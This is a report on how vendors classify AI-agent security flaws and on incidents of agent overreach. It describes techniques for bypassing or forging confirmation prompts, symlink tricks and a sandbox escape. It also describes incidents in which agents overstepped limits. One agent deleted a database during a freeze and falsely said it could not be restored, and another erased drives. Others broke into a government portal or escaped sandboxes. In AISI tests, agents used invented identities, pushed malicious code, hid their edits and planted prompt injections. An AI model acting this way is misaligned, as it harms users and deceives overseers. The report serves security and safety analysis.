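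The ten features also describe the agent rather than the particular action. The tools feature covers how broad the agent's permissions are, and the autonomy feature reflects whether a person approves its actions. None covers whether the user can reverse the action or how much money is at stake. A draft and a payment by the same agent would therefore differ in severity only through their CVSS scores, which don't fully capture reversibility or the money at stake either.

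OWASP's AIVSS gives an agent a higher score if its behavior varies more, regardless of how often a particular attack works. An unreliable attack on an erratic agent could therefore receive a high AIVSS score but fail to qualify for OpenAI's bounty under its 50% rule.

The adjustment for safeguards can lower an AIVSS score below the CVSS score it starts from, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor". This happens because M multiplies the entire score, including the CVSS part. With strong safeguards, the 9.9 in the first example would fall to 6.6, below the original CVSS score of 9.4. OWASP describes the 0.67 limit as provisional and plans to adjust it using evidence from companies. It also warns against averaging AIVSS scores or treating the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 as meaningful.

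## When is bypassing a confirmation prompt a vulnerability in itself?

What a user allowed an agent to do is often hard to establish, but a confirmation prompt makes this easier. If a product's maker promises that it will ask before sending a message, and a stranger's text makes it send one without asking, that action violates the maker's own rule, so triage staff don't have to work out what the user meant.

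Suppose the owner of the mailbox assistant had typed "deal with my email", which arguably allows some replies. If the vendor promises on the settings page that the assistant always asks before sending, it no longer matters whether the instruction allowed the reply. The researcher only has to show the setting, the sent message and a recording in which no prompt appears. This works best when the vendor's promise is definite.

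### Chrome's safeguards

Some of the safeguards that Google described for Chrome's agent in December 2025 are firm promises, and others are looser. The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, so hidden text can influence it. Parker explains that a second model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore checks each proposed action against the user's stated goal. The critic receives only basic details of the action and never the page, so an attacker can't write to it directly. It can veto an action and make the planner try again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

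Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. A separate component, also shielded from web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. In the full design, the agent can read some of these sites without clicking or typing, and can do all three on others. The first version included only the second group.

Finally, Chrome asks the user before certain steps. Ordinary code checks each site against a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and Chrome asks before the agent visits one. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't access directly. But before a purchase, a payment or a message, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or let the user finish. Code can match a listed address every time, but it takes judgment to recognise that a button on an unfamiliar site completes a purchase,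 and Google is still working on the difficult cases.

If the agent opens a listed bank's site or uses a saved password without asking, a fixed check has failed, and Google would find it hard to dispute the report. A bank missing from the list is a weaker case. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* makes a similar distinction for Safe Browsing, the feature that warns people about dangerous sites. It counts a way to get a blocklisted site past the warning as a security bug, but not a dangerous site that hasn't been added to the blocklist yet. By the same reasoning, a missing bank would be an omission for Google to correct rather than a vulnerability.

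A similar distinction applies to limits on sites. An agent breaches a boundary if it types on a site outside its list, but it is a mistake rather than a breach if a component wrongly classifies a site as relevant. An attacker who could reliably cause that mistake might still have a good report, since Chrome's bounty also covers bypassing a safeguard.

The bounty's rule on unconfirmed actions, as The Hacker News reports it, doesn't distinguish between fixed checks and judgments. It therefore seems to cover unconfirmed purchases and messages, even though an agent that tries to pause before them and fails has still done what Parker described.

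Chromium excludes several weaker findings: misleading output, a failure to filter out invisible text, and a harmful prompt that someone tricks the user into pasting. But hidden instructions that lead to unintended actions "may be considered security issues".

In the landlord case, neither Chrome's limits on sites nor the restriction Trail of Bits proposed would help a webmail user. The critic should veto the notice if the user asked only for a summary. If the user asked the agent to deal with the whole inbox, the critic might reasonably allow a message to the landlord, and the confirmation prompt before sending would be the last safeguard. The prompt therefore matters most when the user's request is vague.

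### The prompt never appears

Claude Code runs a command without asking if it classifies the command as safe, and otherwise asks the user first. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that an error in how Claude Code parsed commands let an attacker bypass this confirmation prompt, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Anthropic fixed the error, but NVIDIA's AI red team found another of the same type, which appeared a month later in GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025). Another followed in February 2026, which OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) rates as high severity, with a CVSS score of 7.7.

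That month Anthropic also disclosed that Claude Code could change files in protected folders without confirmation. OSV's *CVE-2026-25722* (2026) explains that Claude Code did not properly check which folder a command would act on.

Anthropic treated all four as vulnerabilities, although the attacker first had to get untrusted text into Claude's prompt. Yet Anthropic told Guan that its code review tool was not designed to resist prompt injection. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic had promised that Claude Code would ask before running certain commands, but not that Claude would ignore untrusted text. The repeated errors suggest that it is hard to write code that recognises every harmful command.

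Some products ask for confirmation only after the agent has acted, or not at all. Wiz, a cloud security company, tested six coding agents for *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026. Windsurf saved the agent's changes before showing the "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, Amazon Q Developer offered an "Undo" button after making them, and Augment showed no prompt. Wiz argues that a confirmation should be "a gate, not an undo button". Undoing an ordinary edit may be enough, but if an attacker has already used the change to get into the computer, clicking "Reject" won't necessarily remove them. Amazon has fixed its product, while Windsurf and Augment had only acknowledged the reports when Wiz published its findings.

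### The prompt describes the wrong action

Wiz's main finding was that a confirmation prompt can appear but name the wrong file. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that redirects to a file somewhere else. A malicious project can include a link with a harmless name. The user then approves an edit to what looks like a project file, but the agent changes a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. In Claude Code, the model correctly identified the real file in its reasoning, but the prompt showed only the harmless name. The fix is to find the link's real destination before asking for approval, and to warn the user if it is outside the project.

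Anthropic replied that the attack fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. The user had said they trusted the folder and had then approved the edit. Wiz answered that consent requires accurate information.

In May 2026, Utevsky (2026) of Adversa AI had described a similar attack called SymJack. The user approves a command to copy a file, but a link redirects the copy so it overwrites the agent's settings. *SymJack* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the vendors' replies, which the table compares with their replies to Wiz.

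| Vendor | Reply to GhostApproval | Reply to SymJack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rejected as outside its threat model | Rejected, but Claude Code later began showing the real destination |
| Google | Fixed in Antigravity | Rejected for Gemini CLI |
| Cursor | Fixed | Declined because it already knew |
| Amazon | Fixed | Not tested |
| OpenAI | Not tested | Closed as a false positive |
| GitHub and xAI | Not tested | No reply |

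Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, was probably consistent. Wiz had reported its finding to Cursor in February, so the company knew about a similar flaw by May. It released a fix in June.

Google rejected SymJack because it considers a user's explicit approval to be intended behavior, yet it corrected Antigravity's prompt in the same month. It may have treated the two cases differently because the SymJack prompt showed the real command and hid only its effect, whereas Antigravity's prompt named the wrong file. OpenAI also cited the user's approval when it called SymJack theoretical.

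Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, so either the warning didn't cover this attack or one of the accounts is wrong. Forkast reports that the problem eventually received a CVE and was fixed in Claude Code 2.1.64. If so, Anthropic came to treat the problem as a vulnerability after first rejecting it.

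Anthropic had already accepted that an unclear prompt can be a vulnerability. When a user opened a new folder, Claude Code asked, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" The prompt didn't explain that answering "yes" would let Claude Code run files there without asking again. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) gives this flaw a severity of 8.8, and Anthropic fixed it by rewriting the warning. Five months later, Anthropic relied on the user's answer to this prompt when it rejected Wiz's report. Better wording makes that answer more meaningful, but a user who trusts a folder hasn't agreed to let later prompts name the wrong file.

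An attacker can also tamper with the prompt's text. Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* describes how hidden instructions can make an agent fill its approval dialog with harmless-looking text, so the user doesn't see the dangerous part. Suggested fixes include limiting the dialog's length and writing its summary only after the command is final. Anthropic classified the report as "informative".

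Microsoft rejected a related report about Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, its code editor. It said the attack was unreliable and required several unusual actions by the user. It also said users are supposed to review and trust the code they run. Microsoft had a reasonable case, because in Checkmarx's demonstration the attacker's formatting changed the dialog only after the user had answered it.

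Chromium's general test for misleading displays is whether they would lead a "reasonable and prudent" user, someone who pays attention but isn't a security expert, to make a wrong security decision. GhostApproval would easily meet this test, because nothing in the prompt would alert a careful person. A stuffed dialog is more debatable because a careful user might scroll through it, although Checkmarx points out that an attacker can put harmless text at both ends.

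### The user approved something broader

Coding agents often prompt the user to trust a folder, and one "yes" can cover many later actions. NameOcean's *The Trust Trap* compares these prompts across several agents. Gemini CLI names the helper programs that the folder would start, Cursor's command-line tool mentions them vaguely, and GitHub's doesn't mention them. All of them offer trust as the default answer. Utevsky, who led the research, argues that developers don't understand what they are agreeing to.

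Vendors rarely accept a report if the user's earlier approval covers the action. Anthropic cited the trusted folder when it rejected GhostApproval, and Microsoft applied a similar principle to Copilot Chat.

Vendors have less of a defence when they chose the broad category of permitted commands themselves. Claude Code came with too long a list of commands that it could run without asking. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an attacker could use these commands to read a file and send its contents elsewhere without a confirmation prompt. Anthropic treated this as a vulnerability. Users had never approved the commands one by one, and many probably didn't know about the list.

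A reasonable test seems to be whether users would recognise the action as part of what they approved. Someone who lets the mailbox assistant answer meeting invitations hasn't agreed to let it give their landlord notice, so an assistant that used the permission that way would have a flaw. Someone who lets it send any message without asking has less reason to complain about the missing prompt, though the injection is still an attack.

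An earlier refusal is easier to interpret than an earlier approval. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* explains that Claude Code, which lets users forbid access to particular files, could still read a forbidden file through a symbolic link. The user had clearly refused access in this case, and Anthropic accepted the bypass as a vulnerability even though it involved the same kind of link as GhostApproval.

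### The user turned prompts off

If users turn confirmation prompts off, an agent that acts without asking is working as configured. The missing prompt is then not a vulnerability, though an attacker's instructions getting through may still be one.

This holds only if the user made the change. Users can legitimately choose a Claude Code mode with fewer checks, but a malicious project could include a settings file that turned on that mode before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. Claude Code then skipped the trust question too. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.53.

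An agent can also ask for confirmation when it shouldn't. In a post on Google's developer forum, *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect*, a user complained that Antigravity kept asking for approval after they had told it to stop. The user reported this as an ordinary bug. The setting failed as clearly as one that skips a required prompt, but the failure didn't help an attacker.

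### The Antigravity reports

Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025 with three settings for running commands. "Off" meant the agent asked first, except for commands the user had listed as safe. "Turbo" ran everything except commands the user had forbidden. The default was "Auto", which let the model decide whether to ask.

Researchers found flaws in Antigravity within days of its release. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes five, some of which he had reported in May to Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed. Hidden instructions could make the model run a harmful command without asking the user, because the "Auto" setting let the model decide whether to ask. Tools connected through MCP had no approval step to bypass.

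*Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) discusses another attack, by the security company PromptArmor, in which a web page made the agent collect a developer's credentials and send them to the attacker. A different researcher had reported a leak through image links and said that Google considered it intended behavior.

Google responded by publishing a page of known issues it was working to fix, which listed data leaks and command execution, both caused by prompt injection. Since Google pays only for the first report of a flaw, these findings no longer qualified for a reward. Rehberger notes that Google began documenting the issues after researchers started reporting them, and guesses that the product's release caught its security team off guard.

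The entry on commands applied only to the "Auto" and "Turbo" settings. If automatic execution was off, Google asked researchers to "please file a report". The same injection could therefore be a known issue under one setting and a reportable vulnerability under another, depending on whether Google had promised to ask for confirmation. This distinction is sensible, but it left out anyone who had kept the default setting.

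The first serious test of this line came from the AI security company Mindgard. Its *Forced Descent* (2025) describes how a malicious project could make the agent plant a program that ran whenever Antigravity started, even after a reinstall. This worked with automatic commands off and the other settings at their strictest. Mindgard reported the issue on 19 November. Two days later, Google closed the report as intended behavior, saying it already knew about the issue, but reopened it the same day after Mindgard objected.

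Mindgard's attack didn't fit Google's invitation perfectly. The agent had only written a file, and Antigravity itself ran the program later, so Google could claim it had kept its promise about commands. Mindgard could fairly reply that people who turn off automatic commands don't expect an attacker's program to run. Another setting was supposed to keep the agent from using files outside the project, but Google's documentation made an exception for Antigravity's own folder and gave the wrong location for it, so this promise was unclear too.

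On 25 November, Google broadened its description of the known leaks to include "tool invocation" and other means. Mindgard complained that Google hadn't told it about the change and that the flaw it had found wasn't a leak. After Mindgard published its account that day, Google passed the report to the product team. Google initially thought the flaw was not severe enough for a reward, but left the final decision to its reward panel.

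A report from Pillar Security in January 2026 matched the invitation much better. Antigravity had a Secure Mode that ran commands in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, and kept the agent from writing outside the project, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*. Lisichkin (2026) found that a file search tool did not check its input properly, so an attacker could use a search to run code (*Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*). Secure Mode checked commands but not this tool. The attack worked with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off.

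Google accepted the report on 24 January, fixed the flaw by 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March, though Lisichkin doesn't give the amount. The original report showed the attack with instructions typed directly into the agent rather than hidden in someone else's file. Google's acceptance suggests that the failed safeguard mattered more than how an attacker would deliver the instructions. The repair is also conventional, since it involves checking the search text and preventing the search program from treating it as an option.

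Another researcher, ndevtk, also relied on Google's invitation. In Secure Mode, the agent could, without asking, change a project's settings so that a program ran the next time the user opened the project. Visual Studio Code, on which Google based Antigravity, requires confirmation before its agent edits sensitive files of this kind, so a fix was already available. The agent could also get around a restriction on reading secret files by changing the list that imposed it. ndevtk lists rewards for several other Google flaws, including $7,500 for one in Firebase Studio, but not for this one, so Google may not have paid for it.

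Google has paid for at least one Antigravity flaw unrelated to prompts. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) reports that the researchers earned a bounty for showing that the Mac version exposed a user's login token to other computers on the network. Google dismissed another of their attacks, which targeted the same kind of token but required access to the victim's own computer.

### Do people read the prompts?

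A bypassed prompt would matter much less if people approved everything without reading it. Checkmarx says that users often ignore security warnings as "boilerplate legalese", and in its work on forged dialogs it blames over-trust, complacency and divided attention. Lisichkin also doubts that a person will catch a suspicious action by an agent that follows outside instructions. These are experienced security researchers' judgments, not measurements of how often people approve harmful actions. But they fit the way coding agents work, because someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a morning is unlikely to read the next one closely.

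Some recent evidence suggests that agents could ask for confirmation less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tests a file system called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also saves earlier versions, so the agent can notice and reverse its own mistakes. The agent corrected itself in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still review every change. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer interactions with the user, and the agent succeeded as often as before.

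The tests don't show whether people would read the remaining prompts more carefully. The method also suits files better than messages or payments, which are harder to reverse.

A prompt also allocates responsibility, even if people barely read it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have rejected reports because the user approved the action, and Checkmarx agrees that users can reasonably bear some of the responsibility. A vendor that relies on this argument should also accept responsibility when the prompt never appears, because the user has then approved nothing.

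Fatigue still affects severity. Suppose 100 people receive the email about the landlord, the injection works every time, and 80 of them would approve the notice without reading it. Bypassing the prompt raises the number of notices sent from 80 to 100, so most of the harm would have happened anyway. If only five people would have approved, the bypass would be responsible for nearly all of the harm. Vendors could estimate these numbers by testing their prompts on users. If hardly anyone refuses a prompt, bypassing it should add little to an injection's severity rating.

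A vendor can blame fatigue when a user approves an action without reading an accurate warning. That excuse is weaker when the prompt misdescribes the action. If the prompt names the wrong file, reading it carefully won't prevent the user's mistake.

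## What happens when an agent oversteps without an attacker?

Agents sometimes overreach, meaning they go beyond what their users asked or allowed even though no hostile input is involved. They have bought groceries, deleted a company's database, erased a drive and invited a stranger to a user's home. In the best-documented cases, the damage was small or mostly recoverable, though sometimes only because the user had a backup. It is much harder to establish how often overreach happens.

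Overreach has at least four causes. The user's instruction may not be specific enough, or the agent may misread a clear instruction. The agent may also ignore an explicit limit, or treat harmless text written by someone else as an order. Many incidents have more than one of these causes.

### Permission to reply

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He asked Muse, an agent Meta had just released, to handle the enquiries. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so that Muse could reply without asking him each time.

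Muse negotiated with a buyer, accepted an offer, shared the address and arranged a visit. Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the buyer turned up late at night and that Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. The buyer waited for about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

Robb had clearly allowed some of this. A seller who enters a pickup address presumably expects buyers to get it eventually, and Robb later learned that his permission covered a reply template containing the address. But he had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit, and permission to answer enquiries doesn't obviously include either. It certainly doesn't seem to include telling a buyer that Robb was at home when he wasn't.

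Muse has a safeguard outside the model, which may have worked as Meta designed it. According to SiliconANGLE, a component called the Sentinel handles every interaction with the outside world, and the agent can't override it. If an existing policy authorizes an action, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, Muse asks the user. Once Robb had permanently allowed Marketplace messages, an invitation to his home probably matched the same policy as a message about the keyboard's color.

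Meta describes separate checks for some steps, including purchases and email. These checks depend on which tool the agent uses, but the harm in Robb's case came from the content of the message. Arntz (2026) warns in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit its user to a meeting. The mailbox assistant could make the same mistake if its user let it answer routine mail and the landlord asked whether the tenant was staying.

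A request can also leave open when the agent should stop. In 2024, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to his desktop computer. The agent connected, then changed the system's software, and the computer would no longer start. Shlegeris hadn't asked for any changes, but he also hadn't told the agent to stop after connecting, which most people wouldn't think to do.

### Eggs and a cache

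In February 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed to log in to grocery delivery services to search them, so the columnist gave it the logins without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. The columnist gave Operator permission to add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. According to the column, which the NZ Herald republished, delivery, priority service, other fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, although Operator reported $19.68. The columnist learned of the purchase from a credit card alert.

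Operator seems to have misread a clear request, since "find" doesn't normally mean "buy". The permission to add eggs may have made the request less clear, but filling a basket to see a price is different from paying for it. Operator also broke OpenAI's rule that it should ask before any purchase. This second failure is easier to prove because it doesn't depend on what the columnist meant.

In December 2025, a misread request did more damage. A developer called Tassos asked Google's Antigravity programming tool to clear a project's cache, a store of temporary files, but it issued a command that erased his whole D: drive, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. Antigravity then suggested recovery software, but Tassos couldn't recover the files. He had already backed up most of them on another drive.

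The user had been using the "Turbo" setting, so he couldn't expect a confirmation prompt, but he hadn't chosen to erase the drive. A user who lets an agent act without confirmation still expects it to act on the right target.

Tassos blamed himself for trusting the tool and Google for letting it issue obviously dangerous commands, according to a report from The Register that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Other users wrote on Reddit that Antigravity had deleted parts of their projects. In July 2026, a user reported in a post on Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, that Antigravity had wiped a C: drive during work on documents and maps. "Security failure" is the user's own label for this incident. These accounts don't establish how many of the deletions came from misread instructions.

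### The code freeze

A user can try to prevent such accidents by stating a limit, but the agent may ignore it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with an agent from Replit. On the ninth day, he found that it had deleted a live company database. Tom's Hardware reports that he asked the agent whether it had done this without permission during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent said it had.

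No plausible reading of a freeze allows an agent to delete a database, so this is a clearer case of overreach than the egg purchase or Robb's keyboard, and potentially a more serious one. According to NDTV, Lemkin also complained that the agent had hidden bugs by making up data and reports.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier state. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself, Fortune (2025) reports. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

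Headlines about the case relied heavily on the agent's confession, in which it explained its mistakes. But an agent's explanation of its own behavior is evidence as weak as its claim to have sent an email, and Replit's agent had already been wrong about the rollback. Even its tool-call logs might not show why the freeze failed to stop it.

Lemkin's freeze was apparently an instruction to the model, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete live data. The limit Robb set after the buyer's visit has the same weakness. According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), Robb told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him. That will probably help, but a rule in the Sentinel would be more reliable because it would not depend on the model following instructions.

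### Orders from harmless text

An agent may also follow instructions in an email or a web page whose author meant no harm. Suppose a landlord sends every tenant a routine email saying, "If you are leaving, reply to this message to give notice." A mailbox assistant might mistake this explanation of a procedure for a task and give notice on a flat its user wants to keep.

OpenAI described a real case in July 2026. It had given an internal model the NanoGPT speedrun, a benchmark for training a small language model as fast as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed those instead, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published a proposed code change on GitHub.

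The benchmark's instructions were an ordinary part of the task, and someone who gives an agent task materials usually wants it to follow them. The conflict with OpenAI's instruction should still have been easy to resolve, because the word "only" ruled out GitHub. It is also hard to blame the conflict for the escape from the sandbox, because even a model that believed it should publish on GitHub had good reason to stop and ask when it found that it couldn't.

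Some defences against injection check each tool call against the user's request. This would help in both examples, but less so for Robb or Lemkin, whose agents were not following outside text. A check that took the freeze into account might have stopped the deletion in Lemkin's case, but Robb's request was itself unclear.

### How companies classified the incidents

OpenAI, Replit and Meta each had to decide whether their product was at fault. They reached different answers.

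| Incident | The company's description | What it changed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs | A mistake that fell short of OpenAI's safeguards | Stricter confirmation and better detection of ambiguous requests |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | "Unacceptable and should never be possible" | Separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a "planning-only" mode |
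| Muse arranges a visit | "No breach of privacy controls" | A clearer permission prompt, according to Robb |

OpenAI had little choice but to treat the problem as a malfunction, because Operator had broken the company's own rule on purchases. OpenAI did not blame the wording of the columnist's request. It also said it was investigating why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so the columnist's case wasn't unique.

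Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also accepted fault, offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Separating the databases is the most convincing of Replit's changes, because an agent working on the development copy can make a serious mistake without touching live data. The planning-only mode lets users discuss changes without letting the agent make them.

Meta was more defensive. David Singleton, an executive at its Superintelligence Labs, first told Robb that Meta had examined similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission. Sood pointed out that people couldn't tell from Robb's screenshots whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Meta's later finding seems right in a narrow sense, since Robb had turned on the permission that Muse used. But he could hardly have agreed to a visit he didn't know about. If Meta rewrites the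 prompt, it will be accepting that users could misunderstand what they were allowing.

Meta took a stricter view of an internal incident in March 2026. An agent gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval, which exposed sensitive company and user data to Meta's employees for about two hours. Meta classed this as a "Sev 1" security event, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). It counted as a security problem even without an attacker because employees could see data they weren't supposed to see. Muse also disclosed something sensitive, but Meta's controls allowed the disclosure.

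Sometimes the user takes the blame. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reports that Meta's director of alignment had to rush to stop an agent from deleting her inbox against her wishes, and that she called it a "rookie mistake". She may be right, but if someone whose job is to keep AI systems under control can make this mistake, a company shouldn't rely on its customers to avoid it.

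Under Google's guidance for developers, rogue actions include accidents, so all of these incidents would qualify. That doesn't settle whether a bounty program should reward reports of them.

### OpenAI's own disclosures

In 2026, OpenAI began publishing incidents involving its agents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six under a new disclosure framework, which appeared in September. OpenAI added four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

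In one of the best-known cases, an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal in June and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Medicare is the country's public health insurance system. Officials said the agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

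A researcher might reasonably ask an agent to collect health statistics, so this case is closer to everyday work than an incident in which someone had asked an agent to practise hacking. The task would normally include downloading public files, but not breaking into the part of a portal that holds non-public ones. Unlike the agents in the egg purchase and the deleted drive, which misused access their users had given them, this agent obtained access that its user had no right to give.

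The Australian government revealed the breach in September, three months after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worry among officials in Canberra. An outside organization may not know that an agent was involved until the agent's developer tells it, whereas a private user can usually see that money or files have gone missing.

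OpenAI's disclosures don't cover all of its agents' misbehavior. Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that its agents reportedly made to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks but hadn't made it public. The company called it a "misalignment" event similar to others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI has since said it needs standards for when to disclose such incidents.

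An incident can involve both misalignment and a vulnerability. When an agent breaks into a portal, its developer has a misalignment problem, and the portal's owner has a security flaw that a human attacker could perhaps have used too.

### The British cyber tests

Agents have overstepped during tests of their hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a challenge in a simulated computer network 122 times with agents based on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten of these runs, in July 2026, in which agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

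In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

The agent also attempted prompt injection, although nobody had attacked it. It tried to plant hidden instructions where other people's AI systems might read and follow them. If one of those attempts had worked, the targeted system's owner would have experienced an ordinary attack, even though no human had planned it.

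AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. But the monitoring that caught the agent wasn't designed to watch the test as it ran, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

These tests differed from ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. The agents' task was to hack something, which itself involves looking for weaknesses and ways around obstacles. AISI also hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people or to leave outside systems alone.

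Some runs contained a mistake that made the agent believe it could only solve the challenge by going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may push models towards breaking rules, but this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. It is also unclear to what extent the agents believed they were still in a test.

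OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models escaped a test environment. Both companies largely blamed small operational mistakes that left agents with internet access, along with tasks that were too hard or impossible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

AISI's results are little guide to how often an agent will misbehave when someone asks it to sort out their email, because that person has not removed its safeguards or told it to break into anything. The results do show that current models can carry out a long series of harmful actions that nobody asked for. The conditions for this also exist outside laboratories, since users set impossible tasks without realizing it and many give agents open access to the internet.

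### How often do agents overstep?

AISI found that agents overstepped in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. Nine of those ten runs used Mythos 5, which overstepped in about 21% of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of 35, about 3%. The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 combined runs.

Even the 21% isn't a reliable rate for Mythos 5 in this test, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left, so one agent's behavior may have raised the total. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is under other conditions.

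ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues released in 2023, was an early attempt to measure overreach in everyday tasks. Testing agents on real bank accounts and mailboxes would be slow and risky, so ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate them. If the agent tries to transfer money, for example, the model generates a plausible reply from the bank. Another model then checks the record for risky actions by the agent. The 144 test cases covered 36 sets of tools, and the instructions typically left out information that a careful agent would ask for or check.

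By the model's judgment, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Human reviewers agreed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be genuine failures in the real world. If that share also applied to the safest agent, it would have had genuine failures in about

0.239 × 0.688 ≈ 0.16,

or 16% of cases, not counting any failures that the judging model missed. The researchers deliberately chose situations in which a mistake would matter, so this was never an estimate for ordinary use. The models are also long out of date.

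OpenAI published figures from its own tests when it released Operator in January 2025. Before it added safeguards, 13 of 100 typical tasks ended in an error that inconvenienced the user. Five of the 13 errors were irreversible or potentially serious, such as sending an email to the wrong person. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for approval before risky actions. In 607 tasks that called for approval, including payments, emails and deletions, it asked 92% of the time on average.

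That sounds high, but people use agents repeatedly. If every risky action has an independent 92% chance of producing a prompt, the chance that at least one of ten goes ahead without a prompt is

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.57,

or 57%. Most of those actions would be what the user wanted anyway, so a missing prompt would often do no harm. It did cost the columnist $31.43.

Asking for approval is also different from asking for clarification. An agent that asks whether it may place an order has already decided that the user wants to buy something. A clarifying question, such as whether "find the cheapest eggs" includes buying them, comes before that decision. OpenAI's 92% figure doesn't measure how often Operator asked clarifying questions.

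Operator often stopped for other reasons, and the columnist considered its constant requests for logins and other information one of its biggest limitations. It asked when it couldn't continue without an answer, but made the purchase without asking because nothing prevented it. An agent that asked about every uncertainty would be exhausting to use, so developers have to train agents to recognize which uncertainties matter. Ideally, Muse would decide how to describe a keyboard but ask before inviting someone to Robb's home.

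*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a more recent report from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR counts only deliberate overreach, which leaves out honest misreadings such as the cache deletion. Of the 44 incidents, 25 also involved deception, and in five of those the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

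Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests of AI models. METR kept only the most interesting examples from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public sources, 21 of them from documents Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of these 24 happened during real use. Companies shared the last two anonymously.

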